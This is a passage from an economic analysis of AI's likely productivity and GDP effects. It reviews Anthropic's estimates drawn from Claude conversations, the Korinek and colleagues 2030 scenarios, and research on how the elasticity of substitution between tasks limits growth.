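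Claude estimated that the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut that time by about 80 percent. The estimated saving was 20 percent for checking diagnostic images and about 95 percent for compiling information from reports. In the most extreme cases, users developed a school curriculum in 11 minutes, which Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI.

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Anthropic matched each conversation to a work task in the occupational database O*NET and took the median time estimates for each task. It expressed each time saving as a logarithm and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. Claude then estimated how workers divide their time among their tasks, for example that programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code. Anthropic weighted the tasks by these time shares and the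 occupations by their share of US wages.

Spread over ten years, Anthropic's total adds 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The corresponding TFP gain is about 11 percent over the decade, close to the 11.5 percent calculated from Merali's inputs using the logarithm. Software developers account for 19 percent of Anthropic's total, more than any other occupation. Restaurants, construction and retail contribute little because few of their tasks appear in the conversations.

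Anthropic's estimate is high because the time savings are very large and because it assumes that everyone uses AI for the tasks where it saves time. Cutting the time for a task by 80 percent means producing five times as much per hour, a logarithmic gain of 1.61. Ten years at 1.8 percentage points a year add up to 0.18. Dividing 0.18 by 1.61 implies that the tasks with savings make up roughly 11 percent of the economy's work, measured by wages, which is only about half of Acemoglu's exposed share. If AI saved 40 percent of the time, as in the writing trial that Acemoglu used, the same tasks would raise labour productivity by only about 6 percent over the decade.

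### How reliable the time estimates are

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates by rewording the question. The answers hardly changed, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, but this shows only that the estimates are consistent. A more informative test compared Claude's estimates with the working time developers had recorded for 1,000 programming tasks from open-source projects. Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own advance estimates.

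The correlation is respectable given how little information Claude had. But it measures whether Claude can tell longer tasks from shorter ones, and it would be just as high if every estimate were twice the true time. Claude did tend to overestimate. If its estimate of the unaided time for a typical task were twice the true time, the true saving would be 60 percent instead of 80, and the logarithmic gain would fall from 1.61 to 0.92. The national estimate would then drop from 1.8 points a year to about 1.0. The test also covered only one field, and only the time needed without AI. Anthropic had no recorded times for work done with Claude.

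The savings also look too large because a transcript ends when the user leaves the chat, and much of the checking and correcting may come later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the same ratio of estimated times in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), but calculates it for each person and day, which at least groups together one person's sessions from the same day.

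People also bring Claude the work they expect it to help with. A lawyer may use it for routine contracts and write the difficult ones alone, but the method applies the saving to all contracts. And some users ask for things they would never have spent 90 minutes on without AI, so they have not saved that time.

Many conversations are unrelated to paid work. Anthropic (2026) reports that 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 were personal and another 19 percent were coursework. Because the method matches conversations to occupational tasks, it can count a student's request for help with an essay as evidence about teachers' productivity.

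Other omissions lower the estimate. The comparison leaves out the time it takes to explain a task to a colleague. The estimate also excludes gains firms might make by reorganizing their work around AI.

### The revision for failed tasks

Two months later, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) lowered the estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They used a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from the API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. Claude judged whether it had succeeded at each task, and it rated about two thirds of its attempts on Claude.ai as successful. They then multiplied the logarithmic saving for each task by that task's success rate.

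They also adjusted for tasks within a job that cannot easily replace one another. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. In this version, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks that AI does not speed up limit the productivity gain for the whole job. The table gives the extra labour productivity growth per year, with the compounded effect over ten years in brackets.

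| Adjustment | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 points (20%) | 1.8 points (20%) |
| Failed tasks | 1.2 points (13%) | 1.0 points (10%) |
| Failed tasks and an elasticity of 0.5 | 0.8 points (8%) | 0.6 points (6%) |

If workers can instead shift easily towards the tasks that AI speeds up, the estimate rises. With an elasticity of 1.5 and no deduction for failures, it is 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points a year, or 24 to 29 percent over the decade.

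The adjustment for failures is probably too small. Appel and colleagues justify it by assuming that workers use AI only for the parts of a task where it is effective, but people often discover a failure only after trying. If a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it, and a third of attempts fail and have to be redone by hand, the average time is 18 + 30 = 48 minutes. Output per hour then rises by 88 percent, compared with the 400 percent that an 80 percent time saving implies. Applied to the national estimate, this would give about 0.7 points a year before any allowance for tasks that hold back the rest of a job. Claude's success rate is also uncertain because the model was judging its own work.

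The agreement of both new samples with the original 1.8 points is also weaker evidence than it appears. Larger samples include more rare tasks, so the researchers had to decide how often a task must occur before its saving counts for the whole economy. They set the minimum at 200 times per million conversations because this reproduced the earlier result for Claude.ai. If they had counted every task that occurred at least 15 times per million, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year, or more than 60 percent over a decade. Some cutoff makes sense, because fifteen conversations in a million are thin evidence that AI can speed up a task wherever people do it. But the data do not determine where the cutoff should be, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

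All of Anthropic's estimates assume that neither AI nor people's skill in using it will improve for ten years, which is certainly too pessimistic. Anthropic found that in February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The difference was still about 4 points after controlling for the kind of task, the model and the country. Some of the difference may reflect who signed up early and who gave up, but practice probably helps too.

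By June 2026, Claude sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that the model carried out with little supervision, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Claude. In a survey linked to the usage records of about 9,700 regular users, 86 percent reported working faster with AI. These users are not typical of the workforce, since about 30 percent of them had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers. The survey also did not measure how much time they saved.

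## The scenario in which US output is 32 percent higher by 2030

Anthropic's estimates from Claude conversations hold AI at its 2025 level. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published a later model from the company's research institute, in which AI improves and spreads until 2030. The model also includes the effects on investment, wages and unemployment. In its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, US GDP at the start of 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

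All five authors did this work for the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic sells AI. Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, its web page where readers can run the model with their own inputs.

### How the model works

The model divides each task into instances, such as a single contract review within the task of reviewing contracts. Firms use either a worker or capital for each instance, whichever is cheaper. Capital includes the computers that run AI. The elasticity of substitution between instances is 0.5, so plentiful AI work only partly makes up for scarce human work.

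In this scenario, AI can affect tasks only in cognitive occupations, which account for 62 percent of employment. It affects all other occupations, from electricians to cleaners, only indirectly. Five inputs describe AI, and the last row of the table is the product of the first two.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
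| Diffusion share | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Task-level gain (logarithm) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Task instances done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The exposed share is a percentage of all the work that people did before AI, weighted by wages, so 50 percent of the total corresponds to 80 percent of cognitive work. The extreme task-level gain of 0.80 is half of the 1.6 that Anthropic estimated from Claude conversations.

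With these inputs set, the model works through three steps for each month. First, AI lowers the cost of some instances, and firms use capital to do the automated ones. Second, this raises demand for capital and therefore its rental price, which is what a firm pays to use a machine for a year. Third, investors supply 3 percent more capital for every 1 percent rise in that price.

Second, firms need fewer cognitive workers. These workers could all keep their jobs if their wages fell far enough at once, but in the model wages close only half of the gap to that level each year, so firms lay people off in the meantime.

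Third, the laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups, but in normal times an hour of searching outside their own group is only 17 percent as effective as an hour within it. Korinek and colleagues chose that value to match official data in which about one in seven unemployed people who find work switch groups. They lower it to 4 percent in the extreme scenario, reasoning that a software engineer does not quickly become an electrician, especially when many others are trying to do the same. The growing occupations also need time to advertise and fill their vacancies.

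### From 13 percent more productivity to 32 percent more output

For the TFP gain in the extreme scenario, the formula from Hulten's theorem multiplies the labour share by the exposed share, diffusion share and task-level gain:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144

That is about 14 percent. The exact solution, which allows for limited substitution between tasks, is 13.4 percent. GDP rises by more than twice as much.

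Growth accounting shows where the rest comes from. The calculation is easiest in log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm) because, unlike percentages, they can be added up. A rise of 32.4 percent is 28.1 log points. The capital stock in the extreme scenario is 56 percent, or 45 log points, above the no-AI path. Capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent, averaging 47, so the additional capital contributes 0.47 × 45 = 21 log points. The table applies the same approximate method, with rounded figures, to all three scenarios.

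| Contribution to GDP (log points) | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher TFP | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| More capital | 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Fewer people employed | −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 8.0 | 29.2 |
| GDP gain in the model | 1.6 | 8.0 | 28.1 |
| The same gain in percent | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |

In every scenario, capital contributes more than TFP. This is more capital deepening than in Acemoglu's simplest version, where the capital stock grows in line with output. In that version, a TFP gain of 13.4 percent would raise GDP by about 23 percent. In the extreme scenario, capital grows by much more than output because automation replaces labor with capital. An insurer that replaces claims handlers with software stops paying wages and starts paying for computing power. Even if the software is barely cheaper, the economy uses more capital, and the claims handlers can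 produce something else.

The GDP gain therefore depends less than one might expect on how good AI is at a task. The paper gives a closed-form solution for an economy in which displaced workers change jobs immediately. The table below uses that solution to recalculate the extreme scenario, changing one input at a time and leaving out the small effect of AI on research. These calculations are new and do not appear in the paper.

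| Input changed | TFP | Capital | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +13% | +67% | +43% |
| Exposed share of 30% instead of 50% | +8% | +36% | +23% |
| Diffusion share of 40% instead of 60% | +8% | +41% | +26% |
| Task-level gain of 0.45 instead of 0.80 | +8% | +65% | +35% |
| Task-level gain of 0.30 instead of 0.80 | +5% | +63% | +31% |
| Automation share of 50% instead of 90% | +13% | +44% | +33% |
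| One new task for every two automated | +13% | +29% | +26% |

The first row is higher than the published 32.4 percent because in that case nobody is stuck between occupations. Slow re-employment lowers output in the extreme scenario by roughly 11 percent of no-AI GDP, partly because investors build less capital when fewer people are working.

Lowering the task-level gain to 0.30, the value in the modest scenario, cuts the TFP gain by more than half but still leaves GDP 31 percent higher. The average wage, however, would be about 9 percent below the no-AI path, because automation shifts all the pay for a task from workers to capital and produces only a small cost saving. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

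In the last row, new tasks for people oddly seem to make the economy smaller, because the model assumes that they return work from capital to people but add nothing to output themselves. If new tasks also brought new products, as they often have, the loss would be smaller and might become a gain. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that new tasks kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 and then ran at about half its pace until 2017. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks at all, unlike either period.

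### Whether investors could supply the capital

The elasticity of capital supply is the most important number that stays the same across the scenarios. It measures investors' response as the percentage by which the capital stock rises for each 1 percent rise in its rental price. Korinek and colleagues reran the model with different values for this elasticity.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 (baseline) | 6 | Unlimited |
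|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, substantial scenario | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| GDP, extreme scenario | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Capital stock, extreme scenario | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

With the same AI, output in the extreme scenario is 21 to 43 percent higher, depending on the supply of capital. That supply affects workers even more. If capital is slow to arrive, its owners can charge more for it and the average wage falls. With unlimited capital, the average wage is 30 percent higher, although workers as a whole still get only about a quarter of the additional income.

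The baseline of 3 is half of a long-run estimate by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, in whose model the economy takes decades to adjust fully. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less than 3, but argue that automated cognitive work mostly needs computing power, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

By a rough calculation, this scenario would require about $19 trillion of extra investment a year, or roughly half of GDP, on top of ordinary investment of about a quarter of GDP. In the model, the capital stock without AI is 3.5 times annual GDP. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown 2026) gives the model's GDP without AI as $33.6 trillion at the start of 2030, so the capital stock would be about $117 trillion. Adding 56 percent means $66 trillion of extra capital, nearly all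 of it built between mid-2026 and the start of 2030.

No large economy invests three quarters of its output. To reach that level, Americans would have to cut their consumption drastically or borrow from abroad on an unheard-of scale. The model allows this because it links the supply of capital to its price and leaves out households' decisions about how much to save. Even with an elasticity of 1, the additional investment would be about a third of GDP each year, and in the substantial scenario it would be about 14 percent.

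The model treats computing power like any other capital and assumes that a dollar buys as much of it in 2030 as in 2026. If chips keep improving, the same expansion of capital would cost less. Spreading the 56 percent expansion over ten years would take additional investment of nearly a fifth of GDP a year, which is still very high but closer to past experience. The investment needed is therefore a much stronger objection to a 32 percent gain by 2030 than to the same gain by the late 2030s.

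### From 1.4 percent of tasks to 30

The starting values, which come from Claude usage data and a Census Bureau survey of firms, imply that people did 1.4 percent of the economy's task instances with AI in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues consider the 14 percent exposed share conservative, because tasks on which AI only assists count as half exposed and tasks for which it is rarely used count as not exposed. With the extreme scenario's gain of 0.45 on each task, AI would have raised TFP by about 0.4 percent so far.

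To reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, AI's share of the work would have to grow 21-fold in three and a half years, doubling every nine or ten months. The substantial scenario requires a ninefold increase, and the modest one about threefold.

The paths are S-shaped curves, so they separate slowly at first. At the start of 2028, AI's share of task instances is about 2 percent in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial and 7 percent in the extreme. Korinek told Brown that it will become clear over the next year or two how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are rising. But a recession or another shock could hide the early differences in GDP, so AI's share of actual work would be a better early indicator.

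Some people close to the project expect a slower course. Jack Clark, the Anthropic cofounder who leads the institute, thinks AI will improve very fast but spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). Charles Jones, one of the paper's five authors, finished an article for the Journal of Economic Perspectives before Anthropic approached him about a job. The article argues that the tasks AI cannot yet do will slow its effects, and that the transformation will probably take decades (Jones, 2026, Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来*). Annual growth could exceed 5 percent once AI has automated almost all of those tasks, whereas the extreme scenario has growth above 15 percent before the end of the decade.

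Moll and Imas do not expect double-digit growth any time soon, and they point out that even Anthropic's model produces it only in the extreme scenario. Moll has also bet against such growth, on terms agreed in August 2026 and listed in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and a partner lose $240,000 if US GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others lose $60,000.

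At these stakes, the bet breaks even for both sides if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. In the extreme scenario, MacAskill would win almost four years early. A bet among five people is weak evidence of the true probability, but it shows that some informed people consider growth at this pace a real possibility within seven years, and that others will give four-to-one odds against it.

### Wages, the labour share and unemployment

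The gains and losses in the extreme scenario are very uneven. The table compares the three scenarios at the start of 2030. Wages and incomes are relative to the no-AI path, and cognitive employment is relative to mid-2026.

| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of GDP over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wage | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
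| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | 0 | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | 0 | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

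Electricians and nurses' aides gain because AI makes designs, permits and paperwork cheap, which raises demand for the physical work that goes with them, and because few displaced office workers manage to move into those jobs. In the extreme scenario, physical workers' total pay rises by about as much as cognitive workers' total pay falls, so workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Their share of income drops from 60 to 45 percent, but 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 60 percent of what GDP would have been without AI. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

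Workers' actual share may already be lower than the conventional 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues use as their model's starting point. Brown reports a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though presumably on a different measure.

Whether cognitive workers lose mainly through lower pay or unemployment depends on how quickly their wages fall. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, total unemployment would stay at about 3 percent, but cognitive pay would be 42 percent below the no-AI path. If wages closed only a tenth of the gap each year, 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, while those who kept their jobs would earn 3 percent more than on the no-AI path. GDP varies much less, from 37 percent above the no-AI path with flexible wages to 29 percent above it with very rigid ones.

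In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring these workers' income to its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, close to what Social Security and Medicare cost together. They add that compensation on this scale for technological change has no precedent.

A less capable AI could leave less of the gain to share after cognitive workers' income is protected. The paper's example keeps the exposed share, diffusion share and task-level gain from the substantial scenario. It assumes that 90 percent of AI use is automation, that AI creates no new tasks, that re-employment is as hard as in the extreme scenario and that the elasticity of capital supply is 1. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, while total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Protecting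 cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

The model probably understates how much displaced workers lose. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day, but Korinek and colleagues cite studies in which displaced workers took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, with the losses concentrated among those who changed occupation. Some economists who read the draft also questioned whether the exposed occupations will shrink at all. If software became much cheaper and customers wanted far more of it, firms might hire more programmers. The model excludes that outcome because its low elasticity of substitution limits how much demand grows when prices fall.

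### Demand, robots and research

The most common published criticism is that the model covers only supply. It calculates how much the economy can produce and assumes that someone will buy it. Nolan notes that people who lose their jobs normally spend less, which can put other people out of work. Korinek and colleagues list this among their omissions, and it matters most in the extreme scenario, where unemployment is 12 percent.

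In this scenario, however, the economy is more likely to run short of savings than of demand while companies are trying to spend half of GDP on new computers, power plants and buildings. Several reviewers of the draft asked Anthropic to say more clearly that the model also leaves out the boost to demand from building data centres. A slump would become a danger if that investment suddenly stopped, but the model leaves out financial disruptions too.

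Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that growth comes from satisfying people's needs and wants, and that few economic studies examine what the additional productivity will be for. She compares the scenarios with the spread of broadband, which added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. The extreme scenario adds more than thirteen points to growth in its last year.

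The model also leaves out rapid progress in automating physical work, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Better robots would raise output further, but they would threaten the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. Other omissions include political opposition, new government policies and catastrophic accidents or misuse. Gizmodo's *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030* suggests that the outcomes missing from the model may be as noteworthy as the ones it shows.

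The model includes AI's effect on research, but this effect adds very little. AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so research spending rises only in proportion to GDP. New ideas also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent in the last year instead of 1.67 percent, and by 2030 it is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. If research spending stayed at its higher level forever, the stock would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but that would take decades.

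This part of the model leaves out the process that people who expect explosive growth consider most important. Research in the model makes everyone somewhat more productive, but it never makes AI more capable or lets it take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues instead include any self-improvement of AI in the model's inputs. According to Anthropic's page, the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that recursively improve themselves. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought it might be too low.

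Reviewers also disagreed about the scenarios. Some told Anthropic that the extreme case is better read as a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understates what is already visible in the data.

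## How much the result depends on work that AI cannot do

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 in their 2030 scenarios, but other studies use values from 0.2 to 10. If AI did every task that people can now do remotely at a computer, the economy could become anywhere from less than 10 percent larger to more than ten times as large, depending on the elasticity.

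### What the elasticity measures

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how much buyers shift toward one of two things when it becomes cheaper relative to the other. If coffee gets 10 percent cheaper compared with tea, and an office kitchen buys 20 percent more coffee per box of tea, the elasticity between them is about 2. The elasticity between left and right shoes is zero, because nobody wants more of one without the other.

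When σ is above 1, people buy so much more of whatever becomes cheaper that it takes up a growing share of their spending. When σ is below 1, the share shrinks. Matthew Barnett's essay on remote work for Epoch AI gives a historical example of each. Powered looms made cloth far cheaper, and textiles grew into a key part of the British economy. Farming also became much more efficient, but it shrank from most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies to 1 or 2 percent of US GDP. Once a sector is that small, further efficiency gains add very little to total output.

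### When digital work costs nothing

The usual way to put σ into a model is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Suppose that labour is the only input, that everyone earns the same and that digital work receives a share s of all income. With output Y, digital work D and other work N all measured relative to their starting levels:

Y^ρ = s × D^ρ + (1 − s) × N^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

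If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As AI supplies more and more digital work, D^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the second term remains. Output therefore approaches a ceiling. If nobody moves from digital work to other work, N stays at 1 and the ceiling is:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

If all the freed workers move to the remaining work, N rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the ceiling is higher:

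new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, the exponents are −1 and −2. When digital work that earns 20 percent of income becomes free, output rises by 25 percent if nobody moves and by 56 percent if everyone does. The table uses the same formulas to show what share of work would have to become free for output to rise by 20 to 30 percent.

| σ | Share needed if nobody moves | Share needed if everyone moves |
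|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain at any share | 17–23% |
| 0.3 | 35–46% | 12–17% |
| 0.5 | 17–23% | 9–12% |
| 0.61 | 11–15% | 7–10% |
| 0.75 | 6–8% | 4–6% |

When σ is 1 or higher, output can rise without limit as digital work becomes more productive. Suppose again that digital work earns 20 percent of income and that workers can move. At σ = 1, each tenfold increase in the productivity of digital work raises output by 58 percent. At σ = 2, a hundredfold increase raises output to about 21 times its original level.

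### Hulten's theorem for large gains

The same function shows how far Hulten's formula, with its fixed shares, goes wrong when gains are large. Baqaee and Farhi showed that the next term in the calculation is half the change in the activity's share. If g is the logarithm of the productivity gain in digital work and workers can move, the correction is:

logarithmic gain in output ≈ s × g − ½ × (1 − σ) × s × (1 − s) × g²

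The table applies it to an economy with s = 20 percent and σ = 0.5.

| Output per hour in digital work | Hulten's formula | With the correction | Full CES function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | +15% | +13% | +13% |
| 10 times as high | +58% | +28% | +34% |
| 100 times as high | +151% | +8% | +49% |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | Not usable | +56% |

Even the uncorrected formula is close for a twofold gain, but it overstates the rise in output by more than two thirds for a tenfold gain. The correction fails at a hundredfold gain because it assumes that the share keeps falling at its initial pace, but the decline actually slows as the share approaches zero. Estimates of complete automation therefore need the full function and a value for σ.

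### Barnett's estimate for remote work

Barnett used GPT-4o's labels, which class 34 percent of work tasks as remote, after checking a small random sample of them by hand. The 34 percent figure counts all tasks equally, although jobs that people can do from home pay more than average.

To estimate σ, Barnett looked at the pandemic. He reasoned that if remote and in-person work were hard to substitute for each other, output would have collapsed when about a third of US workers switched to working from home. GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall could have come from the millions of people who stopped working altogether. Fitting a CES function to US data since 2008 gave him σ = 12.9, a number he says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

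His second source is research on how easily employers replace unskilled workers with skilled ones. A review of 682 estimates found that most fell between 1 and 3, and suggested a true value closer to 4 after correcting for publication bias. For a pessimistic case he used 0.5, a value economists often assume for food and other goods.

Barnett then multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that half of the displaced workers move to other work. At σ = 0.5, output roughly doubles. At σ = 10, it grows more than tenfold, which he considers more likely. That summary is cautious, because his function gives about 30-fold growth for 100 times as much remote work and about 300-fold for 1,000 times. He estimates that ten billion digital workers running nonstop would need computing power equal to about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips.

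The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ. An accountant who began working from home did the same digital work as before, so the move does not show that more accounting can replace plumbing. The tasks that moved online were also the ones best suited to it, and government support propped up spending. Barnett acknowledges that output may have held up because a large share of work was already suitable for remote working. He argues that this would leave his conclusion unchanged, since AI could then replace more work. But the size of the gain would change a great deal. If remote work made up 46 percent of the economy and σ were 0.5, his method would give 2.6 times the old output. Even at 60 percent it would give 4.4 times, still enormous but far below his preferred case.

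A high elasticity today would not rule out a bottleneck later either. Suppose students switch readily between online and classroom courses. A quarter of the work for online courses must be done in person, for example to supervise exams, and classroom courses need a much larger share. At first, cheaper digital work draws students online, so digital work appears to replace in-person work easily. Once everyone studies online, the exams still need supervisors. If in-person work made up 66 of every 100 hours at the start, those 66 hours can support at most 264 hours' worth of online courses, so output cannot rise above about 2.6 times its old level unless more people become supervisors.

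*AI and Scale* (2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, finds this pattern in a model of computer vision fitted to US data. The elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below 1 as automation spreads. Although this is a model result rather than an observation, it shows that extrapolating to a thousandfold change with a constant σ is risky. Barnett's essay does not model a falling σ. Its best answer to the objection is its pessimistic case, in which output still doubles despite a strong bottleneck from the start.

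### Weak links in past automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, argues that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links and use US data to estimate how much these tasks slow growth.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. Most studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital find an elasticity below 1, and the estimates Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ because firms also automate more tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes labour and capital look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

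Computers provide more direct evidence. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If the elasticity were above 1, the steep fall in the price of computing should have raised that share. This is good evidence about computers as businesses have used them so far, but an AI that keeps learning new tasks could raise its share by spreading to more of the economy, even if the elasticity stays low.

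Jones and Tonetti also calculated that if machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. To measure automation, they had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

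This result assumes that weak links exist, so it cannot prove that they do. It also depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer gives a useful figure for the lost growth. Jones and Tonetti call the draft preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement.

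For AI, the draft begins with the limit formula in which nobody moves. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 2 percent at σ = 0.5. Cognitive labour makes up a third of GDP, and if all of it became free, the formula gives a gain of 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (the draft says 18). Charles Jones later published a version in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and the gain is again 19 percent. Those two figures, which together imply σ = 0.2, are reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's version.

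These examples leave out what displaced workers do next. If the cognitive workers in the first version all moved to other jobs at the same productivity, with no new capital, GDP would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. The gap between the results with and without reemployment grows as automation spreads. In another example, machines can do unlimited amounts of 95 percent of tasks, and Jones and Tonetti put the rise in output at 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. If people had done all the tasks before automation and then moved to the remaining 5 percent, output would rise 72-fold.

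The full simulation does let workers move. It also includes research, which AI speeds up, so automation leads to new ideas that allow more automation. Jones and Tonetti ran it under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

If machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 percentage points a year, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti had put that gain at 19 percent in January 2026, and Jones appears to put it at 15 percent in his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In all three versions, the gain reaches the 20 to 30 percent range only after 2060. Whether AI can ever do the last 3 percent of tasks makes almost no difference for 75 years.

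In a simulation where machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 percentage points a year, annual growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income is about 40 percent above the old trend by 2030. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, which the US economy has not sustained since then. It is better read as showing what would follow if such a speed-up began than as a forecast for particular years.

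### When AI keeps taking over more tasks

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, the tasks that limit output because other tasks cannot easily substitute for them. But *GATE*, the Epoch AI model in which world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035, also has weak links. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that GATE sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.61, with a range up to 0.83, and that comparable models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67.

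Growth explodes in GATE because the automated share of work keeps rising. Companies invest in chips and research, which increases the computing power available to train and run AI. More training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and more chips let it do more of each. Output rises, and companies reinvest part of it. When displaced workers can move to other work, making 34 percent of work free at σ = 0.61 raises output 2.9-fold, but making 90 percent free raises it about 370-fold. Even at σ = 0.3, making 90 percent free would raise output 27-fold. The share of work AI can eventually do therefore matters at least as much as σ.

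GATE covers all labour tasks, not only digital ones. It places them on a single scale of difficulty, without separating office work from physical work, and AI can do more of them as computing power grows. It leaves out shortages of training data and the creation of new tasks for people. A single planner decides how much to invest and, in the basic version, knows the future. All of these choices except leaving out new tasks probably make growth faster than it would be in practice. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, which then becomes the bottleneck. The model has only two cases for displaced workers, who either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or never work again.

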